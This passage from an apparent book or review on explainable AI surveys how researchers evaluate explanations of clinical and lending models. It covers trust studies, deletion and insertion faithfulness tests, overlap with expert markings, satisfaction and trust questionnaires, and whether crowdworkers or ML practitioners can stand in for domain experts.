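Explainability can still be a reasonable cue for trust. A stated accuracy figure usually comes from the vendor and may not hold for the patients at a particular hospital, so a doctor might sensibly prefer a tool that gives her some chance of catching its mistakes. But this only makes sense if she can catch them using the explanation. Any vendor can attach SHAP values to a poor model, and as buyers reward explanations more, having one becomes a weaker sign of a good product.

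Health professionals often rank explainability below other factors when researchers ask what makes them trust AI. *Towards HCXAI*, by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, reports a questionnaire with 41 respondents and interviews with six people, in which clinical validation and algorithmic bias both ranked above explainability as factors in trust. The professionals interviewed for *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* treated accuracy and reliability as the main conditions for trusting AI. But people can sincerely believe that validation matters most to them and still respond more to a good explanation when they see one.

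Clinicians don't always trust a tool more when it seems easier to explain. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 68 clinicians each read one of three short descriptions of situations involving AI, called vignettes. Those who read about triage rated explainability at 3.92 on average, compared with 4.47 and 4.54 for the other two vignettes, but ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly between the three. The study was only large enough to detect large differences, and it measured ratings of vignettes, where no patient could be harmed, rather than decisions. A doctor who prefers an explainable tool in a vignette might still follow a more accurate one when treating patients.

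Real explanations can also leave trust unchanged. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) compared four versions of a breast cancer system with different levels of explanation. Clinicians' reported trust in the other three versions did not differ significantly from their trust in the first. After using any version, clinicians reported more trust than they had in AI systems generally beforehand, and the rise was largest, at 0.944 points, for the third version. But the third version scored only 0.059 points above the first. Someone who compared trust only before and after the third version would have attributed to its explanation a rise that happened almost regardless of version.

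The wording of questions can cause the same kind of error. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questions that researchers have used to measure trust, such as whether the explanation adds to the user's trust in the model's predictions, and whether the user agrees that an application "enhances my trust". If a doctor answers yes, researchers learn that she liked the explanation, but not whether the model deserved her trust. One study in the review gathered more informative evidence by tracking how people's behaviour towards the AI changed as it made errors.

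People may also keep trusting a system when they should trust it less. DHInsights describes a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health* in which doctors were still inclined to trust an AI system over their own analysis after seeing results that contradicted the system. Even an accurate explanation that exposed a fault in the model might not lead such doctors to overrule it.

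## Scoring the explanation itself

Researchers usually have to choose an explanation method before any doctor or loan officer has used it, so they need a way to score explanations. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the possible tests into three levels by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

### Three levels of evaluation

The cheapest tests involve no people. A researcher picks a formula as a proxy for quality, such as the number of rules in a rule list, and a computer applies it to thousands of explanations overnight. Some screening of this kind is unavoidable. *Imaginative Thought* reports several hundred algorithms for generating counterfactual explanations alone, and no hospital could try them all on its doctors. But a formula is useful only if it tracks something people need. A list of two rules scores better on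 length than a list of five, even if a doctor learns nothing from the two rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend such tests mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated, though they also allow them when a method is immature or an experiment would be unethical.

At the middle level, people, often without special training, do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's score from an application and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the model to approve the loan. Such studies cost less than studies with experts and can recruit many more participants. In *Describe or Direct?*, for example, medical imaging students used AI explanations to solve staff rostering problems. They strongly preferred output that told them what to do over output that only described the situation, but finding out whether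 experienced clinical staff feel the same would require a study of those staff.

At the top level, experts do the real task, or part of it, and researchers measure whether the explanation helps them do it better, for instance by catching more errors. This is difficult because experts have little time and the experiment needs careful design, but only this level directly tests whether the explanation serves its purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that researchers should compare the software's explanations with ones that people write. A hospital should know, for example, if a heat map helps a radiologist less than a one-line note from a colleague would.

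They hoped that more demanding tests would eventually show which of the easier ones to trust. The results could go in a table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and a measure of experts' performance in each cell. Researchers could then look for formulas that predict those measures, but filling in a single cell takes a whole experiment. Few people have run such experiments. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review of models for kidney disease, found no study that used SHAP, LIME or a similar method and then thoroughly validated the explanations with clinicians.

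### Agreement between explanation and model

Most tests that don't involve people measure faithfulness. Faithfulness is easiest to measure when the explanation is itself a small model, such as a rule list that imitates a neural network. Researchers run both models on the same cases and count how often they agree. But the bail experiment with law students showed that rules can match a model's answers in 97% of cases and still hide its use of race.

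A feature attribution doesn't produce answers of its own, so researchers need another check. One is whether the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its output for a reference case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some methods are designed so that they always pass this check. SHAP is one of them. The check can't detect credit assigned to the wrong input, because moving 10 points from an applicant's postcode to her debts leaves the total unchanged.

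### Deletion tests

A deletion test can detect that kind of error. The researcher replaces the input that the explanation ranks highest with a neutral value, such as the average across applicants, and reruns the model. She then replaces the second as well, then the third, and so on. If the explanation has found the inputs that raised the score, the score should fall quickly.

Suppose a model gives an applicant a 35% risk of default, 15 points above the average. Her postcode accounts for 10 of those points, her short employment for 3, her debts for 1 and her low savings for 1. Explanation A ranks the inputs in that order. Explanation B, which a loan officer would probably find more convincing, ranks debts first, followed by employment, savings and postcode.

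| Inputs replaced | Score with A's ranking | Score with B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
| Top 1 | 25% | 34% |
| Top 2 | 22% | 31% |
| Top 3 | 21% | 30% |
| All 4 | 20% | 20% |

A common way to turn this into one number is to average the drops:

D = (1/n) × Σₖ [f(x) − f(xₖ)], for k = 1 to n,

where f(x) is the original score, f(xₖ) is the score after replacing the top k inputs, and n is the number of inputs. For A, the drops are 10, 13, 14 and 15 points, so D is 13. For B they are 1, 4, 5 and 15, so D is 6.25. A random ranking would get about 9.4 on average, so B is worse than no explanation at all as a guide to what the model used.

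The deletion test has many variations. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) also deletes image regions from least to most relevant and measures the gap between the two curves. An insertion test starts with every input replaced and restores the highest-ranked ones first. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. With simple averages instead of areas, A gets 33 − 22 = 11 points and B gets 26.25 − 28.75 = −2.5.

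Summarizing a curve in a single number can hide a difference that matters to the user. In a comparison of methods for explaining image classifiers, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found that one method's curve fell by far the most steeply at the start but levelled off later. A doctor who only glances at the brightest spot on a heat map should care mostly about the start of the curve.

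Researchers also need a sensible standard of comparison. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested attributions on 30 series of sales figures. Masking the data in the order of the attributions made the forecasts worse much faster than masking it at random, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. That's reassuring, but a random order is easy to beat, because even an explanation with the top input right and the rest in random order would usually do better.

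### Why deletion creates unrealistic inputs

Most models need a value for every input, so "deleting" one means replacing it. Suppose a 22-year-old applicant has worked for four months, and the researcher replaces this with the average of nine years. The model must then score someone who started work at 13. Its training data included no such person, so its output may be close to arbitrary. If the score falls by 8 points, nobody can tell how much of the drop is due to the importance of employment and how much to the unrealistic application. Pasting a grey square over part of an X-ray causes the same problem.

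The values used to replace deleted pixels can determine which explanation method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 photographs. The ranking of the methods changed a great deal depending on whether pixels were replaced with zeros, averages, random noise or other values.

They proved that this can happen even with a model that only adds up weighted inputs. Suppose a lender's model adds 1 point for every €1,000 of debt and 5 points for every missed payment, and an applicant has €10,000 of debt and one missed payment. Setting each input to zero removes 10 points for the debt and 5 for the missed payment, so the debt looks more important. If a researcher instead adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each input, the score changes by an average of 0.5 points for the debt and 2.5 for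 the missed payment, so the missed payment looks more important. Both results are correct, but the first test measures how much each input contributed to the score, while the second measures how sensitive the model is to each input.

Insertion tests gave steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues aren't very reassured, because about 80% of the insertion score built up while the images still looked very unlike anything in the training data. They also found that the usual replacements that removed the most information produced the strangest images, while gentler ones left some information in place. Their own replacement, an image computed separately for each model, improved this trade-off.

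*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists several repairs that other researchers have tried. A method called ROAR deletes the features and then retrains the model, so that inputs with gaps are no longer unfamiliar, but the retrained model isn't the one the hospital is using. Another method, ROAD, avoids retraining by filling each gap with estimated values. Its designers had noticed that the shape of a gap can reveal the answer. If a heat map marks a tumour exactly, for example, deleting the marked pixels leaves a tumour-shaped hole.

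Even a very good score leaves some doubt about what the model did with the original image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) tuned heat maps to score as high as possible on the insertion test, then disabled the internal features that had supported the network's original prediction. The scores stayed high. The marked pixels were enough to produce the answer, but the network could produce it from them using other features.

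Deletion scores are still useful, because a method that scores no better than a random ranking probably shouldn't be shown to doctors. A difference of a few hundredths between two decent methods means much less, unless it persists across several ways of replacing the deleted features.

### Comparing explanations with experts' markings

Another approach is to ask experts where the evidence is. A radiologist outlines the shadow on an X-ray, and researchers measure how well the heat map matches the outline. The usual measure is intersection over union:

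overlap = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in either region.

If the map highlights 100 pixels, the radiologist outlines 80 and 60 are in both, the two regions together cover 120 pixels and the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. Researchers may also report precision, the share of the highlighted pixels that fall inside the outline (60%), and recall, the share of the outline that the map covers (75%).

Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, built an early test set of this kind. In each of 100 photographs, ten people circled the part that mattered most for recognising the object. LIME's explanations of a Google image classifier had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.58 against these markings. In a photograph of a cat, two of the patches LIME highlighted weren't on the cat.

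In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues did the same for chest X-rays with seven heat map methods. Grad-CAM generally came closest to the radiologists' outlines, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes. In da Silva's more recent comparison on lymph node tissue, the maps that best matched pathologists' markings were not the most faithful ones.

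Mohseni and Ragan hoped that future algorithms would agree more closely with people. This is a reasonable goal for the model and its explanation together, but a poor test of the explanation alone. LIME may have highlighted the carpet in the cat image by mistake, but the classifier may also have relied on the carpet, in which case the explanation was accurate.

The pneumonia model that relied on a portable machine's mark in the corner of the X-ray makes the danger clearer. A hospital compares two kinds of heat map. One faithfully shows what the model relied on, and the other comes from a program that finds shadows on lungs without using the model.

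| | Model uses the shadow | Model uses the corner mark |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful map | High overlap | Low overlap |
| Shadow-finding program | High overlap | High overlap |

If the hospital picks the map with the higher average overlap, it will pick the program's map, which would never reveal the fault. A vendor who adjusts its explanations until they match radiologists' outlines could unintentionally conceal faults in the same way. A faithful explanation of a model that uses the wrong evidence ought to look implausible.

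Expert markings are useful once researchers have established by other means that a map is faithful. Low overlap between the map and the markings then counts against the model, and an engineer can inspect the area the map highlights, such as a corner of the X-ray. Researchers can also train a model to rely on a mark they have planted and check whether the map highlights it. In that test they know what the map should show and don't need to assume that the model uses the same evidence as a radiologist.

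Asking clinicians which explanation is better can create the same problem. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study, a senior neonatal doctor said one method made more sense because "it fits with my ground truth". Others in the study saw value in a plausible explanation that challenged their view, and one senior doctor said it would make them think again. If clinicians rated only whether an explanation makes sense, explanations that fit their existing views would tend to score higher.

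### Satisfaction and causability scales

Questionnaires measure how an explanation seems to its reader. The psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues designed one of the best known, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. People rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree, for example, that the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail, or is useful to their goals. Researchers usually average the ratings.

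In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons rated five ways to explain an AI system that recognises anatomy, using a modified version of Hoffman's scale with five statements.

| Explanation | Average rating | "I understand how the AI works" |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the AI's certainty | 4.18 | 4.00 |
| Certainty score for each structure | 4.08 | 3.85 |
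| Similarity of the scene to known scenes | 3.80 | 3.70 |
| Most similar past images | 3.68 | 3.83 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 | 3.62 |

The surgeons rated the certainty map significantly higher than the saliency map. That's useful to a designer, and it makes sense because a surgeon near an artery wants to know how sure the system is. But the right-hand column gives reason for caution, because the certainty map got the highest rating for understanding how the AI works even though it contains nothing about how the AI reached its answer. The surgeons may have meant that they understood the display.

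Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, found a similar problem with ratings of accuracy. Eighty students played patients with stomach trouble over six simulated weeks. An AI doctor called MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely condition but the wrong one, and later switched to coeliac disease. One group received an explanation of each decision, another only a general tutorial at the start, and a third no explanation. MediBot gave every group the same diagnoses, but the students who saw explanations of each decision rated it as more accurate.

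The timing of the questions also mattered. Explanations of each decision raised satisfaction mostly around the change of diagnosis, and made little difference before it or after the case was resolved. The tutorial didn't raise satisfaction during the six weeks, but at the end those who had seen it were more likely than the third group to say they understood why MediBot had changed its mind. A researcher who asked only about satisfaction would have concluded that the tutorial was useless. (Even the answers about understanding were the students' own opinions, since nobody tested whether they could predict what MediBot would do next.)

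The System Causability Scale, which Andreas Holzinger and colleagues published in 2020, is aimed more at medicine. It adapts a standard software usability questionnaire to assess how well an explanation helps someone understand causes. On a scale of 1 to 5, users rate how far they agree with ten statements, for example that they understood the explanations in the context of their work, or that they didn't find them inconsistent with one another. The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50, so the lowest possible score is 0.2. Someone who answers "neutral" throughout gives 0.6, so a score of 0.65 is only slightly better than neutral.

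### Trust scales and their validation

Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published a widely used scale of trust in automation in 2000. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Some are positive, such as "the system is reliable", and others are negative, such as "I am wary of the system". Researchers reverse the ratings of the negative statements before averaging, so a 2 becomes a 6.

To validate a scale, researchers usually begin by checking that its items hang together. They often use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha:

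α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances ÷ variance of the total score),

where k is the number of items. Alpha is near 1 if people who give one item a high rating also tend to give the others high ratings. But five differently worded versions of "I like this" would get an excellent alpha, so the statistic can't show that a scale measures understanding or justified trust. For that, researchers have to check the scores against something else, such as whether ratings of trust fall when the model gets worse.

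*Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that trust ratings would always pass. 275 Spanish health professionals each rated 16 descriptions of clinical AI systems. Explainability had an effect of 0.63 on their trust and the team's agreement with the AI had an effect of 0.64, compared with only 0.10 for the system's stated accuracy. Accuracy may matter more to doctors who see a tool fail than to people reading descriptions, and the size of each effect depends partly on how different the versions were. Still, a vendor could apparently raise its trust score much more by adding explanations than by stating a higher accuracy.

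Participants' initial trust also varied widely in the study, and traits such as age or profession predicted it poorly. If ten doctors rate one explanation and ten others rate another, any difference in ratings may just reflect who was in each group. It's safer to have every doctor rate both, in random order.

Questionnaires still have value. A doctor is the best judge of whether she found an explanation clear, too long or irrelevant to her work, and she won't use one she strongly dislikes. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, three physicians rated AI explanations for 50 cases on seven qualities. The average rating was 3.13 for conciseness, just above the midpoint of 3, but 2.07 for overall clinical usefulness and 1.77 for reasoning about what would have changed the result. The designers could learn from these ratings that shortening the text wouldn't help much.

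Researchers go wrong when they treat such answers as facts about the model or about how well people use it. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* rightly treats its participants' answers about explainability as perceptions rather than as technical properties of the system. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* and found that their favourite explanation format was a written report with a box drawn around the finding. Across all the formats, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

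### Doctors and patients prefer different explanations

Satisfaction also depends on whom researchers ask. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news article from November, describes a study in which physicians and "patient proxies" (people standing in for patients) judged explanations of diagnoses in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the patient proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones.

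One plausible reason is that patients, like refused loan applicants, want to know what they can change, while doctors need the evidence behind a diagnosis to judge whether it is right. Consistent with this, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites an earlier finding that medical doctors preferred the explanations with the most causes.

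Preferences also vary with the decision. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), people who read about a loan particularly liked a counterfactual about the income they would have needed. They liked the most complete explanation less than people who read about other decisions did.

Averaging scores across doctors and patients can therefore mislead a hospital. Suppose doctors rate a list of causes 4.2 out of 5 and a counterfactual 3.2, while patients rate the list 3.4 and the counterfactual 4.4. Both average 3.8, so the hospital might conclude that it doesn't matter which one it buys. It would do better to show doctors the list and patients the counterfactual, after checking that both are faithful to the model.

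## Whether ML practitioners and lay people can stand in for domain experts

Researchers often test explanations meant for doctors or loan officers on students, ML practitioners or crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks online) instead, mostly for practical reasons. A researcher can hire 100 crowdworkers in an afternoon for about $10 each, while a hospital may have only a handful of cardiologists, with little time to spare. These stand-ins can do the simplified tasks at Doshi-Velez and Kim's middle level of evaluation. Whether the results hold for experts depends on how the groups differ and on what the explanation is for.

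### What differs between the groups

A study of lay people can overstate or understate how much an explanation helps experts. A crowdworker may make better decisions after learning from an explanation that thieves test stolen cards with tiny purchases, but a fraud analyst already knows this, so a study of crowdworkers would exaggerate the benefit to analysts. The opposite can happen when an explanation shows that a pneumonia score depends on a certain blood result, and the patient's medication distorts that result. A doctor could catch the mistake and a crowdworker couldn't, so a study of crowdworkers would make the explanation look useless. Researchers therefore can't estimate the benefit to experts by discounting lay results by a fixed amount.

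ML practitioners know more about models than domain experts do, and should know, for example, that a feature attribution doesn't show what causes people to default on loans. They also have more time. An engineer can spend a day on one strange prediction, while a doctor has a few minutes. The doctor is also responsible for the outcome, whereas a crowdworker who makes a mistake loses a small bonus at most.

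The groups also want to learn different things from an explanation, since an engineer is looking for faults in the model and a doctor is deciding how to treat a patient. If a heat map highlights the corner of an X-ray, the engineer should check the training images, but the doctor only needs to know to ignore the score.

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use a model's output and act on it within their existing work. The AI experts concentrated on providing technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians also valued systems for new insights that suited the situation, while developers put performance first. Clinicians reported having little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors, a problem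 that feature attribution would not solve.

Sixteen interviews can't establish how common these views are, and people don't always know which information would improve their decisions. Mingels also found that clinicians' needs varied with their roles and the clinical situation, so one group of clinicians may be a poor substitute for another.

### Who used explanations in practice

ML practitioners were the main audience for explanations when companies first adopted them. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who didn't yet use explanation tools, and the other 30 or so described how their organisations used them. Engineers were the most common users, and they mainly used explanations to check and debug models before release. Domain experts such as loan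 officers and content moderators came second.

Many organisations treated experts' judgement as the standard for a good explanation, and some had experts review explanations before showing them to users. But their tests often involved no experts. Bhatt and colleagues list eight selected uses, three of them meant for loan officers, insurance risk analysts or content moderators. In all three, the organisation compared explanations by whether the contributions add up to the right total, which does not test whether a loan officer can use them.

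The people who described these uses were executives, researchers, engineers and professors, so a loan officer might have given a different account. Most of their organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they may not have been typical.

More recent work doesn't settle whether engineers are still the main users. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) compares the views of industry practitioners and academics, and reports that a key challenge for practitioners is evaluating the quality of explanations. *Position* (2026), which argues that explainability research needs better foundations, includes a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners. Eighteen used interpretable models, and nine of them used only those. But only nine of the 43 worked in industry, too few to show whether the 2019 finding still holds.

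### How well ML practitioners read explanations

*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) gives reasons to doubt that knowing the method behind an explanation lets ML practitioners use it at least as well as a doctor would. Kaur, Nori and colleagues recruited 11 practitioners at a large technology company and gave each a dataset, a trained model and one of two tools. One tool displayed the curves of a generalised additive model, and the other used SHAP to explain a large collection of decision trees. The models predicted whether a person had earned more than $50,000 in 1994.

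The researchers altered the data and wrote questions to see whether participants would notice six common problems.

| Problem | Noticed by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The data were too old for use today | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Someone had filled in missing ages with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Two columns contained the same information about education | 3 |
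| The bands for weekly working hours were arbitrary | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

Participants noticed about 2.5 problems each, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing one, but they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The filled-in ages all belonged to high earners, so the charts showed a sudden jump in predicted income at 38. One participant saw the jump and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

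Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 practitioners. About half saw charts with rearranged labels, which made the least important inputs look like the most important ones. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had paid some attention to the content. But they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did, and roughly two-thirds of all participants rated it favourably. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores on the chart for a single prediction meant. People with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.

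The 2020 study didn't include a group without tools, so it can't show whether the tools did harm. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added such a group in an experiment with 119 practitioners. Those who had charts from the tools gave answers that were 17% less accurate than those without them, and spent about a fifth as much time on the task. Interactive tools didn't solve the problem and took more mental effort. The researchers think people stopped once they had an answer that seemed good enough.

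Doctors might make the same mistake, but we can't infer how often from these experiments. Doctors have more reason to be careful but less time. They might also notice an odd pattern in medical data sooner than an engineer would, as the asthma finding suggests.

### How an AI background changes the reading

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 crowdworkers with no knowledge of programming or AI. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made the same moves but commented on them differently. One gave reasons in plain English, and another only announced each move. The third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were the program's estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring. Participants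 ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how understandable they were.

The robot that gave reasons in English ranked first overall. Of the other two, one displayed numbers and one made announcements. The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements but ranked the robot that displayed them as more intelligent. Many assumed they could use the numbers to debug the robot, although the numbers couldn't show why one move was better than another. The crowdworkers preferred the robot that made announcements on every quality except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. They liked being able to confirm that the robot was doing what it had announced. Some also took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them.

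An engineer who tests explanations on colleagues may therefore produce a screen full of figures that look useful for debugging, and a nurse may trust the same screen because it looks clever. However, the study measured only rankings, and participants made no decisions with the robots' help. The AI group consisted of students, not working engineers, and neither group represented doctors. Ehsan and colleagues checked that the groups had similar ages and levels of education, but undergraduates at one university probably differ from crowdworkers in other ways.

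### Practitioners' guesses about what experts want

ML practitioners might be able to predict what a doctor would find convincing, even if they read explanations differently themselves. *What is Interpretable?* (Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar, 2018) tested this with a neural network that estimates heart failure patients' risk of dying within a year. Fourteen doctors saw various combinations of information about the model and rated their confidence in it. Thirty computer scientists predicted how confident an average doctor would be.

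The doctors preferred four other combinations to the one the computer scientists expected to do best. The computer scientists also expected doctors to gain more confidence from learning whether each patient had survived than from changing a patient's details and seeing how the predicted risk changed, but the doctors' ratings showed the opposite. Lahav and colleagues acknowledge that the results weren't statistically significant, with 14 doctors spread over many combinations. Greater confidence also doesn't mean that trust is justified. The computer scientists' choice is arguably better for justifying trust, since a patient's survival is at least some evidence about whether the model works.

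*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports a large experiment in which developers wrote explanations for readers such as nurses and patients. Most wrote explanations that these readers would not have understood. Enforcing a policy on explanations made the developers comply somewhat better but did little to improve the explanations' quality.

Project teams can also use a substitute without really deciding to. Ferreira and Monteiro (2020), in *Do ML Experts Discuss Explainability for AI Systems?*, observed 11 people at an industrial laboratory as they planned a tool to help geoscientists interpret underground images for oil and gas companies. The team's one "domain expert" was a member of the technical staff who knew the data and the geoscientists' practices well but didn't come from the industry. Someone like that can correct many misunderstandings, but can't report what it's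 like to rely on the tool for a drilling decision.

### Crowdworkers and journalists on the same task

The most direct way to check whether lay people can stand in for domain experts is to give both groups the same task. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) did this with 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*. Each participant judged how truthful eight news items were, first alone and then with a rating from a simulated AI system. The system rated two of the eight items incorrectly.

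Each participant saw one of three versions. The first gave only the rating and basic details about the article. The second added highlighted passages and a readability grade, and the third added a short written explanation instead. People wrote these explanations, sometimes with facts from outside the article, to imitate what a good future AI system might produce.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI system |
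|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

These figures combine all three versions. Schmitt and colleagues report that written explanations improved the crowdworkers' accuracy but did not affect the journalists'. The explanations also made crowdworkers more likely to follow the system when it was wrong.

The evidence on the journalists is far too limited to show that explanations don't help them. The reported test of their improvement (p = 0.72) compares journalists with and without the AI system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. That requires comparing the three versions of the system, which only 8, 9 and 10 journalists used. With eight items each and accuracy near 88%, chance alone would make individual scores vary by about 11 percentage points. The margin of error on the difference between the 8 journalists without explanations and the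 10 with written ones is also about 11 points either way. Written explanations could have helped journalists as much as the whole AI system helped crowdworkers, and the study might easily have missed it. A study of this kind would need roughly 80 journalists per group to reliably detect a gain of five points.

The journalists also had little room to improve, since they already got about seven of the eight items right. And the crowdworkers may have gained from outside facts in the explanations that a journalist could have known already. So it's quite plausible that the explanations helped journalists less, but we can't tell from the study how much less.

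Some other effects were detectable even in these small groups. Journalists rated both versions with explanations as significantly more useful than the basic one, and at the end of the study they also reported significantly more trust in them. From ratings alone, a researcher would have concluded that explanations worked for everyone.

### Junior and senior doctors

Researchers who can't get senior doctors often recruit junior ones, who at least know some medicine. In *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022), 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists read 20 heart traces with help from a simulated AI system. Its diagnoses were right 70% of the time. A cardiologist wrote its explanations and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant.

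The residents and specialists began with similar levels of trust. By the end, trust had risen significantly among the residents but not the specialists, and the residents trusted the system significantly more. The groups also differed significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality. All the participants came from one medical school, but the result suggests that a trial with residents could overstate how much specialists will trust a system.

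### When a substitute is good enough

Lay people can test whether an explanation is legible. A hospital could ask 50 of them which finding raised a patient's score most, and whether a bar pointing left means a higher or lower risk. If 20 read the bar backwards, some doctors probably will too, and the designers can fix it before taking up any doctor's time. But if a lay person doesn't know what creatinine is, that doesn't show whether a kidney specialist can read the screen.

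Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) found in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* that users were more likely to misinterpret highly comprehensible explanations, and were overconfident when they inferred information that the explanations didn't contain. A legibility test should therefore include questions that the explanation can't answer, such as what the loan applicant's score would be without her debts.

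ML practitioners and lay people are sometimes the intended users of an explanation. ML practitioners are the right people to test a debugging tool, for instance, and lay people to test an explanation written for loan applicants. When the intended users are domain experts, substitutes can still help researchers narrow down designs, for example from ten to two, but the researchers may discard the design that works best for experts. It's safer to have a few experts look at all ten first.

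The conclusions researchers can draw from a study depend on who took part. If crowdworkers correctly read an explanation of a pneumonia score, researchers can conclude that people without medical training can follow it. Even if the explanation also improved the crowdworkers' own decisions, that wouldn't show that it will help doctors decide whom to admit.

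## Scoring what experts do with an explanation

Even with the right experts, researchers can measure the wrong thing. To test whether an explanation helps doctors, they might ask the doctors to predict the model's output, rate the explanation, or use it to diagnose patients. The explanation that does best on one test can do worse on another, and of these tasks, only diagnosis affects patients.

### Predicting the model's output

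In forward simulation, a person looks at an input, such as a loan application, and predicts the model's score or decision. In counterfactual simulation, she sees the application and the model's decision, then predicts the decision for an edited version, such as one with the applicant's debts removed. If explanations improve her predictions, she has presumably learned something about how the model works.

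An expert who can predict a model's decisions doesn't necessarily make better decisions herself. Suppose a loan officer learns from explanations that a model refuses everyone who has been in their job for less than a year. She can predict its decisions perfectly, but if the rule is wrong for 30% of applicants and she can't tell which ones, the model's advice is no more useful to her than before. An explanation can also improve a decision without making the model predictable. A radiologist may see from a heat map that the model relied on the corner of an X-ray, and rightly ignore the score, without being able to predict the score for her next patient.

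Simulation tests are easy to run badly. A LIME explanation usually displays the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees it can read off the model's output. Most models are also usually right, so a person can often predict the output by working out the correct answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed tests that avoid both problems. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples of a model's outputs, predicted its outputs for new cases, studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and then predicted the new cases again. The students never saw explanations of the cases they had to predict. The model was wrong on half of those cases, so knowing the correct answer didn't help.

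Hase and Bansal tried five explanation methods on two tasks, judging whether film reviews were positive and whether people earned more than $50,000. Without explanations, the students predicted about 70% of outputs correctly in forward tests and 63% in counterfactual tests. LIME improved predictions on the income task by 11 percentage points, give or take 9. A method that compares each case with a similar known case improved counterfactual predictions by 10 points, with a similar margin of error. No other improvement was statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

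The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. These ratings were a poor guide to whether the students then predicted correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. A combination of several methods was among the best rated on both tasks, but it improved predictions on the income task by only 0.3 points. LIME, however, had both the highest rating and the largest improvement on the income task.

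### Simulation compared with real decisions

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compares simulation with decision-making, using photographs of meals. In one online experiment, 183 people predicted whether an AI system would classify a meal as above a certain percentage of fat. In another, people classified the meals themselves with the system's advice, and 65 of them saw explanations. The researchers simulated the system, which was right 75% of the time. The explanations were either photographs of four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the system had recognised, and everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds.

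| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
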